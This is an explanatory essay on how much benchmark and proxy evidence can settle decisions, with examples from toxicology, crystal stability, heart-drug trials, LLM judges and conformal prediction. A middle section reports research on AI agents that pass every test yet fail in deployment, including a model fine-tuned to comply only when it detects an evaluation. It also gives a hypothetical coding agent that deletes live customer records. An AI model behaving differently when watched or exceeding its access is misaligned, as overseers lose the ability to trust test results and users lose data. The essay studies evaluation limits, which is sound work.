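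A rule that follows the majority in each group was wrong about only 1.19% of held-out compounds. If ρ is 0.85, that error rate implies that only about 1.4% of these compounds are active in SR-p53, compared with 6.2% in the contest's training data. Keeping only compounds with complete labels seems to have removed most of the active ones. A team that passed every compound without looking at any assay would therefore be wrong only about 1.4% of the time. Using the seven assays prevents roughly one in seven of those errors, a reduction that can't be calculated from the 97.9% or the 1.19% without ρ.

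The Matbench Discovery result needs a different caution, because the audit removed information that the benchmark's users have. A crystal is stable if no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. The lowest available energies form a boundary called the convex hull. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes how the benchmark compares about 257,000 candidate structures with the hull from the Materials Project, a public database. Two crystals with the same formation energy can differ in stability because they have different competing compounds. Anyone who knows a crystal's composition can look up these compounds, but Mansouri and Arai's E contains only the predicted energy.

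*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and Benner, 2023) already lists the disconnect between formation energy and stability among the problems it addresses. It scores models by F1, which combines the share of predicted-stable crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that the model finds. The best class of models reached 0.57 to 0.82, and their first 10,000 picks contained up to six times as many stable crystals as a random selection. The benchmark can therefore still help find stable crystals despite the 0%, but nobody should infer stability from a table of formation energies alone. Riebesell and colleagues also warn that a model with accurate energies can still produce many false positives close to the hull, where a small error can change whether a crystal is predicted to be stable.

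### How the grouping changes the answer

Tox21 strings either match or differ, but predicted energies are continuous, so two crystals rarely have exactly the same one and someone has to decide how close counts as the same. Mansouri and Arai's audit tool, released as E-zClap's *BenchCert*, offers four rules: exact matches, bands of equal size, a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and all cases within a set distance. The choice of rule can change the result more than the benchmark does.

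The median certifiable fraction for Matbench Discovery was 0% when Mansouri and Arai grouped the crystals into bands, whether they used 5 bands or 100. It was 25.4% when they used each crystal's ten nearest neighbours instead. The predictions and stability labels were the same in both analyses, and only the group size changed, from at least 2,570 crystals to ten.

Small groups agree more often by luck. A group of one always needs a single action, so if E included each compound's full structure, every compound would form its own group and Cert would be 100%, whether or not E helped with the next compound. Groups of ten have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Matbench Discovery, 18.8% of crystals have the less common stability label, so ten crystals drawn at random would all have the same label with probability 0.812¹⁰ + 0.188¹⁰, or about 12%, even if formation energy had no connection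 with stability. The table repeats this calculation for larger groups and for JARVIS, where the less common label makes up about 21.6% of labels.

| Neighbours | Matbench Discovery: certifiable | Expected by luck | JARVIS: certifiable | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.4% | 12.5% | 27.1% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 13.1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 8.6% | Below 0.01% | 2.3% | Below 0.01% |
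| 100 | 5.2% | Below 0.01% | 0.0% | Below 0.01% |

Chance could explain about half of the Matbench Discovery figure for ten neighbours, but almost none of the 5.2% for a hundred. Formation energy must therefore carry some information about stability. The analysis with bands gave 0% certifiable and a ρ of 1.00 because the bands were too large to show this information. Each band contained at least one exception and had the same majority as the full dataset.

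Even if all n labels sampled from a group agree, the group's exception rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For 50 labels this bound is 5.8%, which is how Mansouri and Arai interpret the 50-compound minimum in their held-out Tox21 rule. For ten labels it is 25.9%, which is higher than the 18.8% exception rate across all of Matbench Discovery, so ten agreeing neighbours can't show that exceptions are rarer nearby than in the dataset as a whole.

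Large groups have the opposite problem, because one wrong label makes a group mixed. Suppose the evidence settles every case, but 1% of the target labels are recording errors. A group of 50 then has about a 40% chance of looking mixed, and a group of 12,848, the typical size with 20 bands in Matbench Discovery, is almost certain to. Cert would be close to zero even though the benchmark settles the decision perfectly. Recording errors affect ρ much less. If a fifth of the candidates were truly positive, the same errors would raise ρ only to about 0.05.

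A mixed group may also matter little because the mistakes cause little loss. Mansouri and Arai offer a loss-tolerant version of the test, which accepts a group if a single action's loss is within a set tolerance of the best choice's loss for every member. Suppose that passing an active compound loses 100 units and stopping an inactive one loses 1, and that a group contains 5 active compounds and 995 inactive ones. Stopping the whole group never loses more than 1 unit on any compound, so with a tolerance of 1 the evidence is good enough to stop them all.

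That version is based on the worst case in each group, so it can allow mistakes that do little harm, but a mistake's rarity makes no difference. Mansouri and Arai also define a version that minimises average loss. It would pass the group, because passing all 1,000 compounds would lose 500 units, while stopping them all would lose 995. A single false "active" label could make the worst-case version stop a harmless group, but would hardly affect the average. The average-loss version suits a team that screens thousands of compounds and absorbs its own losses, while the worst-case version is easier to defend when each mistake affects a different person.

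A team should fix the grouping before it sees the target labels, and base it on differences that the benchmark can measure reliably. If the prediction error is 0.1 units, a rule that separates candidates 0.001 units apart is sorting them by noise. The team should also report the group sizes and ρ next to Cert, because little trust should be placed in a nonzero certifiable fraction that appears only with tiny groups or a 0% that appears only with enormous ones.

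### Agents that behave identically in every test

The same argument applies to AI agents, with the test record as the evidence. Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers an auditor who can only watch what an agent does and wants to show that the risk in deployment is below some limit. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has seen and done so far.

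For any safe policy, we can imagine another that acts the same way in every history the tests can reach but fails in some history that occurs only in deployment. Both policies produce the same test records, so they belong to the same evidence group. That group is mixed, because only the safe policy should be deployed.

For example, the software company might test its coding agent only on copies of old projects, while some repairs in deployment give the agent access to the live billing database. Suppose one agent would ask before changing customer records there, and another would delete any data that blocks the repair. If no test offered access to a live database, the company cannot tell the two agents apart from the test records, whatever score it computes from them.

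Both compounds in the Tox21 pair are real, whereas Liu constructed the unsafe policy for the proof. The proof shows that the tests do not rule out such an agent, but not that the company has one or that training is likely to produce one. Srivastava (2026) proves similar results in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* and states the same limitation, that worst-case models need not resemble typical ones.

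In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning alone to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when it did not. Santos-Grueiro presents the model as proof that this can happen, but does not estimate how often it does. The paper adds that tests remain useful for finding failures and for bounding behaviour under the conditions they cover.

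### Failures that tests reach only rarely

In many cases, the tests could reach the dangerous history but rarely do. According to Liu, if each test episode reaches it with probability ε, an auditor who only observes behaviour needs on the order of 1/ε episodes to have a fixed chance of detecting the failure.

If each episode has probability ε of reaching the failure, the chance that n independent episodes all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), or about 3/ε. For a failure rate of one in a thousand episodes, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 clean runs, and Srivastava gets 2,996 from a slightly more cautious approximation. For a rate of one in a hundred, 299 runs are enough.

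Kaur uses these figures to defend safety benchmarks as well as to criticise them. Seven of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of those seven is good evidence against a failure rate as high as one in a hundred. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for equally good evidence against a rate of one in a thousand. A model that failed at that rate would still get a clean result on a suite of 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. A clean run of 520 supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

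For the company's own threshold of 5 failures per 100 merged changes, 59 clean trials would meet the same standard. But the company might accept deleting customer records at most once in 100,000 repairs, and would then need about 300,000 clean trials.

These counts assume independent episodes, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template yields 25 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the effective sample size by 3.4, so the evaluation needs roughly 10,000 runs instead of 2,995.

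Testers can do better than random sampling if they know where to look. Kaur describes a hypothetical testing campaign that provokes a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. Srivastava proves that adaptive questioning gives no such advantage in the worst case, but does so by scattering the dangerous inputs at random, so that no question is a better guess than another. Real failures, however, often have recognisable causes. The harder problem is estimating the 90% and the 10%, which requires trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or safe.

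### What could close the gap

More tests of the same kind still measure only the failure rate under test conditions. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads where snow is rare. A failure caused by snow could affect one test in a thousand but almost every trip in a snowy region. Kaur states formally that without an assumption linking test conditions to deployment, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

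Liu calls such links bridge assumptions. One is that the tests cover the situations that matter. The company could run the agent on a full copy of the billing system, with real bug reports and a database that appears to be live. The tests could then cover the missing histories, assuming the copy resembles the original in every respect that affects the agent's behaviour.

That assumption is hard to check for a model that can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives this ability as a reason for evaluators to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Such evidence enlarges E and may separate two models with identical test records, but it has its own error rate. In Srivastava's analysis, an auditor can use an internal probe to estimate deployment risk only if they know the probe's accuracy and have samples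 from deployment. A team that measured that accuracy on deliberately corrupted models would be assuming that the probe is equally accurate on a model that went wrong by itself.

With a structural restriction, the company doesn't have to predict how the agent will behave. If the company gives the agent no password for the live database, the careful agent and the reckless one can do equally little damage there. The bridge assumption then concerns the access controls, which engineers can inspect and attack directly. But the agent can no longer make repairs that need the database.

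Srivastava also recommends monitoring after deployment, which replaces the assumption about test conditions with observations of real ones. Monitoring works for bugs whose effects engineers can reverse within the 60 days that the company's claim covers. For deleted records, it works only if the company has backups and notices the loss before overwriting them.

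## Why a correlated proxy can look reliable and still choose wrongly

Benchmark evidence may be useful even when it can't settle every case, and people who defend it usually cite a correlation. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A proxy label can lead to the wrong action even if it correlates with the target label at 0.7, which sounds like a fair basis for a decision. The remedy depends on the cause of the error.

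### Correlations do not chain

A team often knows that an action correlates with a higher proxy value and that higher proxy values correlate with a better target. It then expects the action to improve the target.

Suppose the software company scores coding agents by adding two marks, one for tidy code and one for working repairs. The marks have equal variance across agents, and neither predicts the other. An agent's amount of style training fully determines its tidiness mark and has no effect on its repairs. Style training and working repairs then each correlate at 0.71 with the total, but they do not correlate with each other.

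Whitehill and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments*, use geometry to explain how an action and a target can both correlate positively with a proxy but not with each other. Subtracting the mean from a list of measurements and scaling the result to length 1 turns the list into an arrow in a space with one dimension per case. The correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6°. If the action lies 45.6° to one side of the proxy and the target lies 45.6° to the other, the action and the target are about 91° apart, and their correlation is slightly negative.

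If the action has correlation a with the proxy, and the proxy has correlation b with the target, the correlation between action and target can lie anywhere from ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). When a and b are positive, the lower end is above zero only if a²b² > (1 − a²)(1 − b²), which simplifies to a² + b² > 1.

| Action and proxy (a) | Proxy and target (b) | a² + b² | Possible correlation of action and target |
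|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.97 | −0.04 to 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.28 to 1.00 |

Whitehill and Ramakrishnan consider software that estimates stress or engagement from people's faces. In their example, a stress detector correlates at 0.87 with a standard questionnaire, and the questionnaire correlates at −0.26 with test results. Depending on how the detector's errors relate to test results, its estimates could correlate with those results at −0.71 or at +0.26. A researcher who found the positive correlation would conclude that stressed students do better.

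The limits of the range are extreme cases. If every direction of error is equally likely, the expected correlation is the product of the detector's accuracy and the true correlation, here −0.22. Even so, Whitehill and Ramakrishnan estimate a roughly 20 to 30% chance of getting the wrong sign with the sample sizes and accuracies found in recent emotion research. The chance falls as the sample grows or the detector improves.

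More data helps there because random errors rarely line up with the action in a large sample. It would not help the software company, because style training raises exactly the part of the score that is unrelated to repairs, and a sample of a million agents would give the same zero. The assumption of equally likely errors is least safe when developers train towards a benchmark, since they tend to raise whichever part of the score is easiest to raise.

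### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

Medical researchers call a proxy for a patient's outcome a surrogate endpoint. One of the best-known failures of a surrogate endpoint involved extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the trial's drugs, CAST enrolled 1,498 people who had at least six extra beats an hour between six days and two years after a heart attack.

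The trial included only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by the proxy in every participant. The investigators then randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. These are the deaths over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
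| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Non-fatal events, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were equally common in the two groups, so monitoring for milder harm would not have revealed the danger. According to the review, doctors have often extended the result to kinds of heart disease that CAST did not study.

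A smaller trial shows how a proxy can look good partly because of who is left to measure. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a study by Cowley and colleagues, who gave the drug lorcainide to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. By the sixth week, nine people on the drug had died, compared with one on the placebo. That week's heart recordings could not include the people who had died. Among the patients recorded, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues called the drug an effective treatment for irregular heartbeats and noted that they had not designed the study to assess survival.

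*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) formally defines the *surrogate paradox*, in which, on average, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate causes a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing that the surrogate affects the outcome therefore doesn't rule out the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk of the paradox.

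A treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a drug could suppress extra heartbeats and also make a fatal rhythm more likely. That would fit the deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), although the investigators reported that they did not know the mechanism.

A third factor may also explain the link between surrogate and outcome. Damaged heart muscle could cause both the extra heartbeats and the deaths, in which case a drug that suppresses the beats would leave the damage in place. This alone would explain why the drug doesn't prevent deaths, but not why it would cause them.

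VanderWeele also asks whether the treatment changes the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. The following invented case, with two equal groups of patients, illustrates this.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on extra beats per hour | −10 | +2 | −4 |
| Effect of one more beat per hour on the risk of death | 0 | +1 point | +0.5 points |
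| Drug's effect on the risk of death | 0 | +2 points | +1 point |

In this example, the drug reduces extra heartbeats on average, and extra heartbeats raise the risk of death on average, yet the drug raises the risk of death. The drug has no side effects, and no third factor is involved.

A surrogate can also hide a benefit, leading a team that relies on it to drop an effective drug. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints a diagram by Fleming and DeMets in which a treatment works through a pathway that the surrogate does not reflect.

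Even a proxy that correlates perfectly with the outcome can lead to the wrong decision. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) considers a trial in which the surrogate and the outcome correlate perfectly within each group. Suppose that a patient's percentage risk is exactly a tenth of some blood marker without the drug and a fifth of it with the drug. If the drug lowers the average marker from 40 to 30, the average risk still rises from 4% to 6%, because the drug doubles the risk at any given marker level.

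The inference would be safe if, once we knew the surrogate, the treatment gave no further information about the outcome. This condition, called the Prentice criterion, applies to a particular treatment, so a surrogate that works for one kind of drug may fail for another. For example, statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Combined hormone therapy also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

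*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes testable conditions that rule out the average form of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average but worsens the outcome on average. Even a treatment that helps on average can still harm some of the people whose surrogate improves, and the paper cites work by Ma and colleagues (2021) on how large that share could be. Researchers can also compare a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome across many past trials, but this requires target labels from every trial.

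### Agreement across prompts and choice within one

A correlation computed across many prompts can hide a weak correlation among the answers to each prompt. Many AI systems use best-of-n selection, which means they generate several answers to a prompt and return the one a language-model judge scores highest. Developers often check the judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests whether a respectable correlation leads to good choices.

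The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and four answers to each prompt. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a stored quality score for each answer served as the reference. Landesberg measured *recovery*, the judge's improvement over random choice as a percentage of the improvement from always picking the best answer. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

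Each score is the average for its prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference give those answers low scores. That agreement raises the overall correlation, but it can't help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt. That choice depends only on the deviations, and the judge's deviations correlate with the reference's at just 0.27.

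Landesberg reports that differences between prompts make up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r(between) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r(within)

The second term, which comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the judge's 0.47 correlation comes from differences between prompts. A judge whose scores gave no information about which of the four answers was best could therefore still have had a correlation of 0.41.

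GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, and the system had to pick among them at random.

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two answers at a time and asked which was better. Across 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could evidently tell many of these answers apart, but the scoring format had hidden the differences.

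This remedy did not help with four answers. Landesberg ran a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair among the four, and recovery was lower than with ordinary scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. The tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which helped raise recovery. A team should test the judging format with as many candidates as it will face in deployment.

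Easy cases inflate the correlation too. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the good ones. Rescaling the scores to match the reference raised the correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but left recovery almost unchanged, because it kept the answers in the same order.

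| Judge | Overall r | r within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it would have been a good guide to which judge to use, though a poor one to whether any of them was good enough. Landesberg similarly allows that it can be useful for comparing whole models, where people want averages over many prompts. All five judges are from 2025 or earlier and the most recent did best, so a current one may do better.

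### Many judges, few independent opinions

Taking the majority vote of several judges can make up for one judge's unreliability only if the judges make different errors, because shared errors don't cancel out.

Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If their errors were independent, it would be σ²/n, so the panel is as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore as precise as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

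Two papers measured this for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 reading questions to nine models from seven families. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, using pairs whose preferred response was already known.

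| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far from the near-certainty that nine independent opinions would justify. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5%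 alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Hard questions would produce some correlation even among judges with nothing else in common. To account for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall. When Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one of their two datasets and fell slightly on the other.

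GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate than the small open models (91 to 93% on the first dataset), but had a larger share of their mistakes in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same tendency across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often this happened, even if they came from different companies.

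A judge can share errors with the model it is judging, and it then marks the shared wrong answers correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and especially of models from the same company. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks right answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

Hossain and colleagues made a panel's errors more independent by adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on the same data this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. More independent errors help little if the added judges are often wrong, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number doesn't predict a panel's accuracy.

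How votes are counted affects claims of statistical significance. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted all 1,000 votes from ten judges as separate observations found a significant difference 79% of the time. Counting each pair once reduced that to 52%. A team that compares two systems this way should therefore use the number of pairs as its sample size, however many judges voted on each.

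### Noise that moves the proxy and the target together

Errors in a proxy can also match errors in the measured target, which makes a weak proxy look strong. This is common in online experiments, where a company shows a change to a random half of its users and compares them with the rest. Companies care about slow outcomes, such as whether subscribers stay, but have to decide sooner, so they look through past experiments for a quick measure on which the effects tracked those on the slow outcome.

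An experiment estimates a change's effects on clicks and on how long people stay from the same group of users. If the half that sees the change includes more keen users by chance, that half will click more and stay longer even if the change does nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make the two estimated effects rise and fall together.

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, without the scaling that keeps a correlation between −1 and 1. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) expresses the expected covariance between the estimated effects on two measures as a sum. For experiments with n users each, split equally into two groups, it is the covariance between the true effects plus 4/n times the covariance between the two measures among individual users. The factor of 4 arises because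 each estimate is the difference between two averages, each over n/2 users.

The added term can reverse the sign of the measured covariance. People who click more also tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. Suppose the true effects on clicks and purchases have a covariance of −1, and the user-level covariance is 500,000 in the same units. With a million users per experiment, the added term is +2 and the company measures +1, so clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. With ten million users per experiment, the term shrinks to +0.2 and the company measures −0.8. Running more experiments of the same size does not shrink the added term.

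Bibaut and colleagues, most of them at Netflix, checked 96 comparisons from the company's experiments. The apparent slope between a short-term and a long-term measure was about 50% larger with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the added term removed about 63% of the bias at the median.

The correction better estimates how strongly a proxy and a target are linked, but it can make it harder to choose among proxies. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando and gives a small example. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target and shared noise of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. Without correction, their measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction shrinks the gap to 0.2 but leaves the random error from having few experiments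 unchanged, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to be equally sure that A is better.

That argument holds only if the better proxies also have more shared noise, as they tended to at Zalando. In simulations based on the company's data, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the heaviest correction. When Provenzano removed the shared noise, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60.2%. With misleading headlines, the shared noise makes the wrong proxy look better, so the correction is worth making.

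Provenzano checked the pattern by splitting each experiment's customers in half, then comparing a proxy's effect in one half with the target's effect in the other. Because the two estimates come from different people, the chance errors in them aren't correlated. Any company that keeps records for individual customers can run the same check before deciding whether to correct for correlated errors.

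### What the top score contains

Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score also selects for errors that happen to be favourable. Suppose each candidate's score is its target value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal spread. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the target. Among 100 candidates, the top score will on average be about 3.5 standard deviations of the target above the mean, and half of that excess will be error. Among 10,000 candidates, it will be about 5.4 above the mean, and half will again be error. The larger search finds a better candidate on average, but the score overstates that candidate's quality by more.

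The problem gets worse when some scores are noisier than others, because picking the top scorers can then select mostly the candidates measured least accurately. Suppose two groups of candidates are equal in size and quality, but the errors have half the target's standard deviation in one group and twice it in the other. About 98% of the candidates scoring more than 3.35 target standard deviations above average will come from the noisier group, where on average only a fifth of a score's distance above the mean reflects the target.

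Measuring the winner again removes the luck, because the new error is not expected to be favourable, but it doesn't remove an error that repeats. If the software company rescored its best agent, the agent would still get credit for tidy code every time.

Testing a selection method can overstate its payoff if the same customers are used to make the decision and to measure the result. Provenzano asked how much a company would gain on its target by launching whatever the chosen proxy favoured. The uncorrected method earned a reward of 0.249 when the decision and its payoff were measured on different customers, but appeared to earn 0.562 when both were measured on the same customers, because the chance variation that led the company to launch a change also made the launch look successful. Netflix also judges proxies by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*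 (2025) describes how the company compared launch rules by their estimated total return on the target measure over 123 past experiments, and then adopted a new proxy.

### A proxy that fails its own test

A proxy can also look much worse than it is. Companies that train large language models often test training data on small, cheap models first. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether this works by training models of several sizes on ten collections of text. Their largest model had 760 million parameters (the numbers a model learns) and needed 175 times as much computing power to train as one with 57 million.

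Small models did no better than random guessing on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have discarded these results. Yet the training collections that gave a small model a lower loss on these tests, meaning that it gave more probability to the right answers, generally did the same for the large model.

Loss can improve while accuracy stays at chance. If better training data raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 10% to 20%, but a wrong answer still has 40%, the model gets the question wrong both times. The increase still shows that the data helped, and a larger model trained on the same data may give the right answer the highest probability.

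This is also better evidence than most proxies have. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the training data and measured the effect on both the proxy and the target, so their correlation is between the effects of the action itself. No such evidence existed for extra heartbeats before CAST. But each test has only ten points, one per collection, and with so few points even an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98.

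The results also varied with the model's size and the test. A model with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less computing power than the largest, had results that tracked the largest model's well on four of six test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Even the 57-million-parameter model, whose average results tracked the large model's well, was less useful for predicting its results on individual SQuAD questions. A developer could reasonably use the 57-million-parameter model to choose between two collections of text, but not to predict which questions the large model will get right.

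## What a statistical guarantee calibrated on proxy labels covers

Conformal prediction works with any prediction model and has a stated error rate, whereas a correlation doesn't show how often a team's decisions will be wrong. The method uses the model's past errors to set a margin around each new prediction, and the margin contains the recorded answer at a rate the user picks in advance. If the recorded answers are proxy labels, the guarantee applies only to proxy labels.

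### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a model predicts the formation energies of crystals, in electronvolts per atom, and a team wants a margin wide enough 80% of the time. In the split version of the method, the team keeps its calibration data out of training.

1. The team holds out nine crystals with known formation energies and records how far off each prediction is.
2. It sorts the errors: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.40.
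3. It multiplies 80% by the number of cases plus one, which gives 8, and takes the eighth-smallest error, 0.19. If the result isn't a whole number, it rounds up.
4. It attaches that margin to each new prediction. A prediction of −1.00 becomes an interval from −1.19 to −0.81.

Before anyone measures a tenth crystal, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. If it is one of the eight smallest, it is at most 0.19, so it has at least an 80% chance of being within that margin. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though the margin will be wide. But the ten crystals must be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

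The 80% coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets of nine crystals. A margin from one such set will usually have a true coverage between about 57% and 96%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true coverage will usually be between 78% and 82%. The 80% is also an average over crystals. If two thirds of them are oxides, the margin could cover 95% of the oxides and only 50% of the rest.

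A similar method can limit the error rate of decisions. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies it to a language-model judge that picks the better of two answers or abstains, using human preferences as the calibration labels. For a 10% error target, each accepted verdict scores −0.1 if it matches the human choice and +0.9 if it doesn't, and the method picks the loosest confidence cut-off at which the scores total −1 or lower. With 100 accepted verdicts, nine mismatches give −1 and pass, while ten give 0 and fail. The limit is −1 rather than 0 to allow for the next verdict being wrong. In the paper's tests, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

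A valid guarantee can still be nearly useless. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, calibrated a filter that deletes doubtful claims from AI-written biographies, so that at least 90% of the answers would contain no unsupported claim. The filter met the target but kept only 3.1% of the supported claims. Empty answers count as containing no unsupported claims, and 30% to 75% of the answers came out empty, depending on the target. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports valid sets of ratings for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but for fluency and consistency the sets averaged 4.47 to 4.99 of the five possible ratings.

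### The same margin on another response

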